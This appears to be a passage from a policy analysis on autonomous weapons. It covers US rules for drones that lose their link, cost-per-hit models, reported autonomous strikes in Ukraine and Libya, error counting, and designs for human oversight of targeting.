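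Two other provisions now largely determine what a weapon must do when it loses its link. One, a general design rule, requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a link, the weapon cannot obtain that input, so it has to stop, or at least wait until it reconnects. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. A weapon with permission to search a whole district for a day could lose contact after five minutes and still be within its limits.

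The other provision defines a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator may select a single target or a specific group of targets. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. A drone that searches for an approved type of target after losing its link is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if a person chooses every target while the link works. Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

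| Fallback behaviour | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, return or wait | Allowed | Allowed |
| Continue to a chosen target | Allowed | Allowed as semi-autonomous |
| Search an area for an approved type | Prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | Makes the weapon autonomous; senior approval unless exempt |
| Attack anything recognised | Prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | Makes the weapon autonomous; also conflicts with the design rule if it ignores intended limits |

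The deletion may have changed little in practice, because designers could already seek approval for an autonomous weapon in 2012. But compliance with the old sentence was easy to test, because an inspector could cut the link and watch what the weapon did. Judging compliance with the current text requires an argument about definitions and intentions.

If engineers modify a non-autonomous weapon so that it searches when jammed, the modified weapon generally needs its own approval, and commanders in the field may not make such a change without it. But the deputy secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which arise often in a long war. The waiver does not cover the general design rule. There is also little public evidence of how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through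 the review.

The directive exempts an autonomous system from senior review if it defends an installation or a crewed vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack, engages only objects, and has an operator supervising it. To count as supervising, the operator must be able to stop an engagement even when the system fails, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. An air-defence interceptor that goes on choosing targets after jamming has cut off its operator therefore arguably does not qualify for the exemption.

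The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably does not cover a cable drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact. If the maker adds software that takes over when the cable breaks, the drone is no longer purely hand-guided and the directive probably applies.

### Has the rule changed in 2026?

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. No published replacement had turned up by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text that is not public, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 wording.

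Military planners have a serious reason to want a permissive rule. War on the Rocks notes that American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where weapons that abort whenever they lose contact might be of little use. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, raised the opposite concern in a letter to the defence secretary, asking how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

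The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would restore the lost-communications requirement and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It would prevent a weapon that has lost contact from engaging individual targets, groups, "or general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorised operator has not selected.

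The added words are meant to strengthen the rule but could weaken it. On a strict reading, a drone searching for tanks would violate the bill because it still picks an individual tank that nobody selected. On a lenient reading, the drone may attack any tank it finds because the operator selected "tanks" as a type. Lawmakers could settle this by stating whether selecting a type is enough.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the annual defence bill, also in June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. Operators cannot take manual control while the link is jammed, so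 the fail-safe requirement would help then only if it also governed what the weapon does until the link returns. The records and the repository could show how often weapons lose their link.

### A worked choice

The running example can show what each setting costs. A radio drone with terminal guidance costs $800 per sortie, including $200 for the operator, and hits half the time if the link lasts until a person has marked a target. Suppose 60 of every 100 sorties lose the link before that point. The army is considering three settings:

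- Abort. The army loses the drone and scores no hit.
- Wait, then return. One drone in five reconnects and then hits half the time, which gives the 10 percent hit rate that the earlier example assumed after early jamming. Half of the others get home, and each saves $600 in drone and electronics.
- Search a bounded area for an approved type. The drone needs $300 of electronics instead of $100, which raises the cost of every sortie to $1,000 because the operator still has to fly the drones that keep their link. Of the 60 drones that lose it, 27 hit valid targets and three hit invalid ones.

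The table assumes, generously, that people never choose an invalid target.

| Setting | Cost of 100 sorties | Valid hits | Invalid targets struck | Cost per valid hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | $80,000 | 20 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Wait, then return | $65,600 | 26 | 0 | about $2,520 |
| Search | $100,000 | 47 | 3 | about $2,130 |

Searching costs the least per hit, but all three settings exceed the example army's ceiling of $2,000. The army can still afford to have its weapons wait and return in its most heavily jammed sectors if its other hits cost $1,600 each. The average cost per hit stays below $2,000 as long as no more than 43 percent of hits come from those sectors.

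The ranking also depends on how heavy the jamming is. The search electronics add $200 to every sortie, even when the link holds, so waiting and returning is cheaper per hit until about 41 percent of sorties lose the link early. On Jajcay's front the share was at most 37 percent. Under these assumptions, waiting and returning would have been cheaper there while also keeping a person in charge.

At 60 percent, the main advantage of searching is that it scores more hits per sortie. The army would need about 181 sorties to score 47 hits by waiting and returning, compared with 100 by searching, which is a serious problem if pilots are scarce. It would also spend about $118,600, or $18,600 more than by searching. Cable at $20 per kilometre is a better way to keep the choice with a human, since 47 hits would take only about 104 sorties and cost $14,900 more than searching.

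The army should therefore use cable where it is available and can reach the target. If a radio drone loses its link before a person has marked a target, it should wait and then return, but if the target has already been marked, it should continue. For targets too far away for a return flight, aborting is the safe default. The army should consider letting a drone search for a target only where commanders have good evidence that civilians have left, the approved type of target doesn't resemble anything civilian, and the search lasts minutes.

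The case for an exception depends heavily on what the three invalid targets are. Spending $14,900, about the price of 30 drones, to avoid hitting plywood decoys is a poor use of money, but the case is much stronger if one of the targets is an ambulance.

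## Count the errors when no person chooses the target

The figure of three invalid strikes in that example is an assumption, because no army has published an error rate for weapons that choose their own targets. Outsiders know of only a few cases, and only through people's accounts. Most of the people giving those accounts have a stake in them.

### From Libya to Chasiv Yar

The oldest well-known case has never been confirmed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had helped hunt down retreating fighters in 2020, and that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel gave no evidence that a drone had chosen a target by itself and did not say outright that one had killed anybody, though news outlets reported the incident as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said an operator had to order each attack.

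In June 2026, drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about ten quadcopters that reportedly attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said that nobody could watch the drones' video and that "everything it sees will be killed."

The results he described were more modest: a couple of soldiers and a truck, or about three targets for ten drones. If each target took one drone, the other seven missed or hit something that nobody has reported. Later inspection with piloted drones also couldn't establish which weapon had destroyed the truck, because the area was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front. Few civilians remained there, so the test could not have shown how the drones would behave around them.

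Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since it officially fields no such weapons. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the episode as evidence that armies fight better with people in the loop. A single mission with no published hit rate is weak evidence for or against that view.

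### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) writes that the drone had no pilot, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

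The Molniyas that investigators recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Without a link, nobody could have piloted the drones or marked a target during the flight, but they could still have been flying to preset coordinates.

Investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. An expert at CSIS called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the computer alone doesn't prove this, because a drone can use the same hardware just to navigate. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

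The strongest evidence is the data on the module. Ukrainian officials said it was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which objects, including propane tanks, it was trained to attack. Nobody outside Ukraine has published an examination of that code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the modules were its own, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

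Russia's wider use of AI-driven drones is better established than the individual case. Zakharchenko (2026) reported the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia three days before the deaths, in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*. Russia had already used another AI-driven drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us found none of the equipment an operator would need to control them.

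According to the Ukrainian account, a person chose this petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. The software then chose what to hit on the site, most likely the propane tanks. That puts the attack close to the line between machine target selection and guidance. If the drone could attack only that station, the software chose little more than an aiming point, but if it would have attacked similar tanks nearby after failing to find these, the software chose the target. The published evidence does not settle which is true.

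It is also unclear how to count the deaths in an error rate. People had trained the software to recognise propane tanks and sent the drone to a civilian petrol station, so the attack would have been wrong even if it had gone to plan. The immediate failure was that the drone did not get round a building on its way in. The software did not mistake a civilian for a soldier. A pilot might have seen Bubynets running and turned away, or might have hit the tanks and killed more people.

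### The tests in Crimea

Ukraine has tested a similar weapon. Shortly after losing his post as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, adds that the drone was not in mass production.

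Fedorov's account is better evidence that the tests he described happened than Kokhanovskyy's is for his own, because Fedorov ran the ministry and had little to gain by inventing them. But it provides almost no information about errors, because Fedorov did not say how many strikes there were or what they hit. He is also a committed advocate of such weapons, and said this was one of the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the tests. That could mean that the drones attacked only equipment, or that nobody had been able to check.

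### Why these drones flew without a person

Jamming is the best-documented motive, though in Zaporizhzhia the important jamming was probably of satellite navigation. A petrol station does not move, so a drone that could determine its own position could attack one by flying to its coordinates. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said in an interview relayed by the Russian site Lenta.ru that the new Molniyas carry descriptions of particular buildings and vehicles and navigate by camera, so they need no satellite signal. He expects Russia's long-range Shaheds to change in the same way, and Ukraine's long-range drones to need a solution to satellite jamming too.

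If so, the software in Zaporizhzhia may have replaced a set of coordinates rather than a pilot's decision. The erosion argument applies when an army removes a person from a choice they used to make. No one ever chose a preprogrammed drone's target in flight, and adding a camera that can find the target may even make the drone more accurate.

The evidence for saving operators is more general. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible to keep soldiers alive, and Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets. But no source attributes any of these attacks to a shortage of pilots. Ukrainian pilots also attack targets in Crimea by satellite link from distant control rooms, so the tests there were not Ukraine's only way of reaching the peninsula.

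Massed attack explains these cases least. Russia launched the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia in waves, but a few pilots could easily have handled a group of six, or the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar. No one in any of the cases said that targets were appearing faster than people could approve them.

### What a wrong strike can cost before the saving disappears

In the running example, a hit costs about $2,440 when a pilot chooses the target over 20 kilometres of cable and about $1,820 when software chooses. Machine selection therefore saves $620 per hit. Wrong strikes reduce that saving:

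expected error cost per hit = wrong strikes per hit × loss per wrong strike

A wrong strike is one on anything that is not a valid target. The drone it uses up is already part of the cost per hit, so the loss here means only the further damage. If software makes one more wrong strike per hundred hits than a pilot would, the saving disappears once the average wrong strike costs more than

$620 / 0.01 = $62,000

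| Extra wrong strikes per 100 hits | Average loss that cancels the $620 saving |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $620,000 |
| 0.5 | $124,000 |
| 1 | $62,000 |
| 5 | $12,400 |
| 11 | about $5,600 |

The last row matches the running example, in which one in ten software-chosen strikes hits something invalid, or about 11 wrong strikes per hundred valid hits. If ten of those destroy plywood and the eleventh does $62,000 of damage, machine selection saves no money.

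The threshold depends on the price of cable. At $30 per kilometre, letting software choose the target saves about $1,070 per hit, and one extra wrong strike per hundred hits cancels that saving only if a wrong strike costs more than $107,000. At $6 per kilometre there is no saving. Where radio works well enough for terminal guidance, letting software choose costs more than having a person choose, even without counting the software's errors.

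### What belongs in the loss

Hitting a decoy is the error that adds the least harm beyond the cost per hit. That cost already includes the lost drone and the extra sortie needed to destroy the real vehicle. The enemy also learns that the decoy works, which the cost per hit doesn't include.

Strikes on an army's own soldiers are much more expensive. If losing and replacing a trained soldier costs $100,000, one death per 160 hits cancels the saving. The army also loses indirectly, since troops may hesitate to advance under drones that might attack them, and commanders may have to keep soldiers out of areas where the drones are searching.

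When civilians die, the attacker may have to pay compensation and may lose the help of local people who report enemy positions. The enemy may retaliate against the attacker's towns or drop a restraint it had kept until then. Enemy soldiers who believe that a machine will not accept their surrender have a reason to keep fighting.

For a country that depends on foreign aid, the largest loss may be a cut in that aid. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally gives $2 billion a year and that a widely reported strike on civilians raises by one percentage point the chance that the ally will halve its aid. The expected loss is $10 million. One such strike per 16,000 hits would cancel the saving, and Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claim to hit about that many targets every 16 days.

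These numbers are guesses, and they can differ enormously between two armies using the same drone. Russia probably lost little or nothing by killing three people at a petrol station. If an army counts dead civilians as no loss, the formula will favour machine selection however many civilians the software kills.

A money figure cannot settle whether machine selection is lawful or right, because it measures the attacker's losses and not the harm to the people struck. The law forbids attacks on civilians however much money they save, and it weighs unintended civilian harm against military advantage, not against the price of cable. At 360,000 hits a year, roughly what the Unmanned Systems Forces claim, one extra wrong strike per hundred means 3,600 extra wrong strikes a year, which would not be acceptable even if each cost the attacker less than $62,000.

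Some people object to software choosing targets even when it chooses correctly. One academic told New Scientist that letting a machine kill soldiers was a theft of human dignity. A lower error rate does not answer that objection.

### Camouflage, decoys and weather

Most of what is known about recognition errors comes from people who build or buy the software, and there are no public combat figures for camouflage, decoys or fog. Manufacturers and officers told CSIS that software struggled with camouflaged targets. Kramer (2026) reports almost the reverse in *Enter the killer robots*, saying that AI in Ukraine is most useful for tasks such as helping a pilot pick out a camouflaged tank in a forest.

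Software can work well for alerting a pilot to possible targets and badly for choosing targets without one. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects, of which ten are tanks. It recognises nine of the tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, which is about ten objects. A pilot who checks all 19 finds the nine tanks and loses a little time on the ten false alarms. A weapon that attacks everything the software flags makes more wrong strikes than right ones, even though the software classifies about 99 percent of the objects correctly.

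Camouflage reduces the number of tanks the software finds, decoys increase the number of false alarms, and bad weather can do both. If fog cut the correct detections to five and raised the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, only about one flagged object in seven would be a tank. The engineers could set the software to flag fewer objects, but then it would miss more of the real tanks. These rates are invented, but whenever valid targets are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces a lot of wrong strikes.

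Official trials have tested an easier task. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial in which seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed, according to the Ukrainian news site prm.ua. About that many would be expected to pass if each attempt had a three-in-four chance of hitting, which is in line with the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS's interviewees reported for guided strikes.

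But a pass required only hitting the vehicle, so it did not show that the software could tell an army truck from a farmer's. The ministry says a person still decides whether to strike. The trial was also far too small to measure rare errors. To be 95 percent confident that software makes fewer than one wrong strike per hundred, testers need about 300 strikes without a wrong one. The trial allowed at most 21, three for each of seven companies.

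Recognising people is harder than recognising vehicles. A representative of DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns, warned that AI could mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one if their uniforms were similar (The Public, *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*). Fedorov's aides said in the spring that recognition software was aimed mostly at equipment, not soldiers. Targeting equipment lowers the risk of confusing uniforms, but armies also drive vans and pickup trucks that look exactly like civilian ones.

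Training on real footage should help. Ukraine has more than five million annotated battlefield videos, some of which show people running or hiding as drones approach. Surveillance and attack drones filmed them at the front, so the videos presumably show far more armoured vehicles than school buses. Software trained on them may therefore be least reliable where a wrong strike does the most harm.

### Tired pilots also make mistakes

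Supporters of machine selection rightly reply that the comparison should be with real pilots, who are often exhausted, frightened and looking at a poor image. Kramer reports that self-targeting drones can search for a category of object more precisely than a human pilot can, and that some experts want AI to be mandatory in future weapons because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what is below them.

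Having a person choose the target also does not protect civilians when that person intends to harm them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately killed civilians they could see on their screens. An autonomous drone that could recognise only tanks would not have attacked them.

Yet nobody seems to have published a rate of wrong strikes for pilots either, so the claim that software errs less can't be checked against published figures for either one. The relevant figure is the difference between the two rates. If a wrong strike costs $100,000 on average, the saving is gone once software makes 0.62 more of them per hundred hits than pilots do. If pilots make more wrong strikes than software, counting errors strengthens the case for machine selection.

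Software errors are also more likely than pilots' errors to occur together. One pilot may misread a vehicle after a bad night while the pilot at the next screen reads it correctly. But every copy of a recognition program has the same weaknesses, so a shape that fools one drone will tend to fool them all. With pilots, a thousand hits might include ten wrong strikes, give or take a few. Software with the same average could make almost no wrong strikes for months and then hundreds in a few days, when the enemy introduces a new decoy or the first snow changes how everything looks. Commanders could then stop using the software, but only if they learned of the errors.

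If software can detect things that tired people miss, an army can have it warn the pilot or block a strike that looks wrong. That would keep much of the gain in accuracy while a person still chooses the target. It does not work when the drone loses its link to the pilot before the strike, which is when armies most want the software to choose alone.

### Why attrition hides the errors

A drone without a link, unlike a cable drone, sends back no video, and if it works as intended it destroys its own camera and computer. Small Wars Journal notes that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The UN commission on Kherson, by contrast, could draw on videos that Russian units had posted.

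Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack because some of the drones did not explode and nobody had encrypted their modules. Future attacks may be harder to reconstruct. The AI version of the Molniya carries a separate circuit that detonates it when someone opens the top cover, Beskrestnov says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Publicly known cases therefore come disproportionately from drones that malfunctioned over a city with a functioning forensic team, rather than from strikes in places like a farm track between the lines, which leave a crater and some plastic among many other craters.

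The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose Russia launched 30 self-targeting drones a day, or about 11,000 in a year. If only one strike with civilian deaths were documented, the software might be very accurate, or nobody might be able to reach the front to check.

Checking strikes for errors gets harder in a long war. An army short of reconnaissance drones will use them to find new targets before it uses them to inspect past strikes, and the ground may change hands before anyone can inspect it on foot. Suppose an army makes ten wrong strikes in a thousand and checks one strike in twenty at random. There is a 60 percent chance that it will find none of the ten and conclude that its software makes no errors.

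Real checks on strikes are not random. Ukraine's points scheme gives a unit using drones without a link a reason to film its hits from another aircraft, but much less reason to film the strikes that went wrong. To get an unbiased error rate, an army would have to inspect every strike or a random sample. If inspection added $100 to each sortie, a hit by machine selection would cost about $220 more, over a third of the $620 that machine selection was supposed to save.

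## Choose oversight that works with little time and no link

Inspecting strikes afterwards is one way to keep people in charge of weapons. There are several others, and each fails somewhere, so an army has to match the design to the conditions. Four questions help:

- Does the design work when the weapon has no link?
- Does it work at high tempo, when many targets appear within minutes?
- Does it work with few operators?
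- How much does it add to the cost per hit?

The running example can supply the costs. The baseline is machine selection with no oversight, at about $1,820 per hit.

These four questions test only whether a design is workable. A form that a commander signs every morning without reading would pass them all, so the design must also ensure that someone understands the use of force, decides on it and is accountable for it.

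### Approval of every strike

The strictest design has a person approve each target. In their *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Congress to reserve the final decision for members of the armed forces. They said that, at a minimum, a human operator must decide to approve and engage a target.

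If the radio link holds, a hit on a human-chosen target with terminal guidance costs $1,600, which is $220 less than the baseline. Using 20 kilometres of cable instead, at $20 per kilometre, a hit costs about $620 more than the baseline. Human approval fails when the link breaks before the operator chooses a target, or when targets appear faster than operators can decide.

In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, object that a late approval may be worthless. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what the software has already decided, and they write that the click may "become a ritual". They also cite another retired general's comparison between a tank gunner, who could count as ready for battle after identifying 80 percent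 of vehicles on flash cards, and experimental algorithms, which reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. Those figures come from different tests, so the gap is hard to interpret. The objection to rushed approval is sound, but it hardly applies to a pilot who has two minutes to look at a truck.

Wesley and Poynton were responding to the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the word "or", a person who only watches might satisfy the requirement.

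A more demanding clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Nobody can verify a target that software finds in mid-flight with no link unless a second drone or an observer is watching. The bill exempts missile defence.

### Supervision with a veto

An operator with a veto is on the loop, watching several weapons at once. The baseline cost already includes a tenth of an operator's time, so a veto by radio adds nothing to it.

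A veto needs the link as much as approval does, but losing the link is more dangerous with a veto. The strike goes ahead because no one can stop it, whereas a strike that needs approval does not happen.

Protecting the link also eliminates the saving. Adding $400 of cable to an $820 sortie raises the cost per hit to about $2,710. Having a pilot choose every target over the same cable costs $270 less per hit, because the pilot does not need $300 of selection electronics. The veto becomes cheaper than the pilot only if an operator's time costs more than about $330 per sortie.

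Vetoes are also weak when events move fast. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes two Patriot accidents in 2003. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person had to take a deliberate step before firing. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at an American F/A-18. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot. A veto therefore works best when added to an earlier human choice, for instance when an operator picks a drone on radar and can still cancel the interception.

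### A minimum decision time

ARI wants Congress to write its five-second minimum into law. ARI bases the lower end of its range on the studies of drivers. For the upper end, it cites research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much less effective.

The minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions about people and vehicles when time is not critical. It would exclude systems that stop incoming projectiles, such as those that protect a tank from rockets within milliseconds. Operational commanders could waive it for a mission but would have to notify Congress. The aim is to make anyone who wants to remove human oversight justify doing so.

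For ground attack, adding the five-second minimum to an 18-minute sortie raises the cost of a $1,600 hit by only about $7. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour moves 56 metres in that time, and guidance software can usually follow it. Interception is harder because a jet drone at 600 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in the same five seconds. ARI concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that engages at machine speed.

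ARI's wording has a loophole because it would require only that five seconds elapse between a machine's recommendation and the attack. If 20 recommendations appear together, the waits can run at once, leaving the operator a quarter of a second per target. A better law would require five seconds of one person's attention for each target. One operator could then approve no more than 12 targets a minute, so 60 targets arriving within a minute would need five operators.

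A minimum review time also doesn't ensure that operators think before they fire. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew could have followed a five-second rule and still fired. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training and a display that shows the basis for each recommendation.

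Without a link, a minimum decision time achieves nothing because no operator can use it. ARI itself calls jammed communications the strongest military case for removing the person, so commanders on a heavily jammed front would probably request waivers constantly. A year-long waiver for the whole front would abolish the rule where it matters most. Each waiver should cover a named area, expire within days and replace the missing operator with tight limits set in advance.

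### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) sets out the fullest version of advance authorisation. It proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that will be out of contact or will act too fast for anyone to follow. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

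Most of the work comes before signing, when the commander simulates possible situations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow the simulation down for weapons that act faster than people can think, and speed it up for long, uneventful missions such as undersea surveillance.

The resulting document describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It also gives the legal rules and the commander's aims and attitude to risk. It separates the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and it covers safety, damaged weapons and records. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should have to understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for it.

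During the mission, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive, and it sends its records when contact resumes. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the software. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95 percent confidence.

Devitt argues only that an army that believes a weapon is justified should have to write down its reasons, not that any particular weapon is justified. Devitt also warns that medical directives have a poor record, because a patient's condition changes quickly and what happens often differs from what the patient planned for. The reply is that planners can limit a machine to situations they can foresee, and that it will not change its mind. But a drone can detect only the differences someone has trained it to measure, whereas a doctor may notice that a case is not the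 one the patient had in mind.

A brigade that flies thousands of sorties a month cannot run a simulation for each one. If planning costs $2,000 in staff time and covers 100 sorties, it adds about $44 per hit. Staff can reuse the parts of the plan that cover the weapon and the law, but they must set a new area and time for each mission.

### Deveraux's case for judging the whole engagement

Deveraux (2026), a strategist at the US Army War College, argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. People also design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux wants policy to define the human judgment required across all these steps. Deveraux notes that the current directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but hardly explains what a commander must do before using an autonomous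 weapon.

The proposal has four parts:

- Certification: operators would qualify through coursework and simulated missions, much as the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes do.
- Authority: brigade or even battalion commanders could release the less controversial weapons, while those sent deep into enemy territory would need a higher headquarters.
- Restrictions: staff would complete a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, target types and the time a weapon may go without human contact.
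- Accountability: units would investigate unintended attacks and report them to a shared database, as they do for aviation accidents.

Deveraux points out that the American military has accepted similar weapons before. During the Cold War it had a naval mine that rested on the seabed, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo when it heard a submarine. People decided where to lay the mine and what type of target it would attack, but did not select the individual submarine.

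The checklist would fill a gap. But Deveraux also wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control, and a standard that every weapon meets cannot help anyone judge an oversight arrangement. Article 36 made the same complaint about the British government's promises in 2013. Oversight would therefore depend on the restrictions, and Deveraux leaves most of those to commanders.

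One of Deveraux's own examples shows how much limits on search area and mission length matter. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small munition that searched for ground targets by itself, but never fielded it. According to a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

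### When earlier approval is still control

A commander who approved a type of target hours ago has not decided on this particular attack. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how, as autonomy increases, human judgment moves into design and authorisation, and deliberation at the point of action disappears. As a result, nobody is there to see if the crew has climbed out with their hands up.

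Tight limits on area and time can answer much of this objection. A commander who has just seen four armoured vehicles in a field, and approves attacks on armoured vehicles there for the next few minutes, has in effect chosen those four. Wider limits leave more room for something unexpected to happen. Measured as area multiplied by time, approval for a square 20 kilometres on each side for a day covers 7,200 times as much as approval for a square two kilometres on each side for 20 minutes.

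The answer works in open country that civilians have left, but not in a city, where a street can fill with people in a minute. It does not solve the problem of surrender anywhere.

### A worked authorisation

Wesley and Poynton imagine a one-hour authorisation to attack armoured vehicles, and Deveraux imagines a "minefield from the sky" that attacks only armoured or tracked vehicles. Neither says how large an area the attacks would cover. Suppose a commander approves 20 minutes of attacks on armoured vehicles inside a square two kilometres on each side, in a sector where jamming will break the link.

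The commander needs to know several things before launch:

- Where friendly vehicles are. At 40 kilometres an hour a vehicle covers 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so every friendly unit within that distance needs an order to stay out. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, which software may not be able to tell apart.
- Which protected vehicles might be there. Some ambulances are armoured, as are some cars that aid workers and journalists use, and a bulldozer has tracks like a tank.
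- How old the information is. If the last reconnaissance picture is 30 minutes old at launch and the flight takes ten, the picture is an hour old when the authorisation ends.
- How well the drone knows its own position. An error of 200 metres in each direction enlarges the area at risk from 4 square kilometres to nearly 5.8.
- Whether anyone has tested the software on these vehicles in this season and light.

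Much could still change. If civilian vehicles enter the square at an average of two an hour, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one arrives during the 20 minutes. The drone should not attack that vehicle, but it may be next to something the drone does attack. A crew may surrender, or friendly troops may capture a vehicle and drive it away. After the drone's first hit, the next armoured vehicle to arrive may have come to evacuate the wounded.

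The authorisation should therefore lapse at a fixed clock time. If the 20 minutes began only when the drone arrived, a late launch would keep the approval in force after the information behind it was out of date. The authorisation should lapse earlier if the drone can no longer establish its position, or if it detects something the commander did not expect, such as more vehicles than reconnaissance found. Once the authorisation lapses, the drone must abort or return. If the link returns, the operator should take over the decision. Drones without a link cannot report their hits to one another, so the commander should send no more of them than there are known targets, and wait for new reconnaissance before sending others.

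These limits reduce the number of hits. Suppose that 40 of every 100 drones find no target in time, and half of those return, saving $800 each. The other 60 hit valid targets at the usual rate of 45 percent, which makes 27 hits for $66,000, or about $2,440 each. That equals the cost of a hit over 20 kilometres of cable. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers are invented, but it suggests that advance authorisation is not especially cheap once the limits are tight enough to count as control. Its advantages are that it works beyond the reach of a cable and takes little of an operator's time.

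### Stricter rules for attacks on people

Most proposals treat attacks on people more strictly than attacks on machines. Wesley and Poynton would require the most direct human review in populated areas and for human targets. The Red Cross goes further and wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as Devitt notes. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, but opposes a short list of permitted targets because it would make the weapons much less useful.

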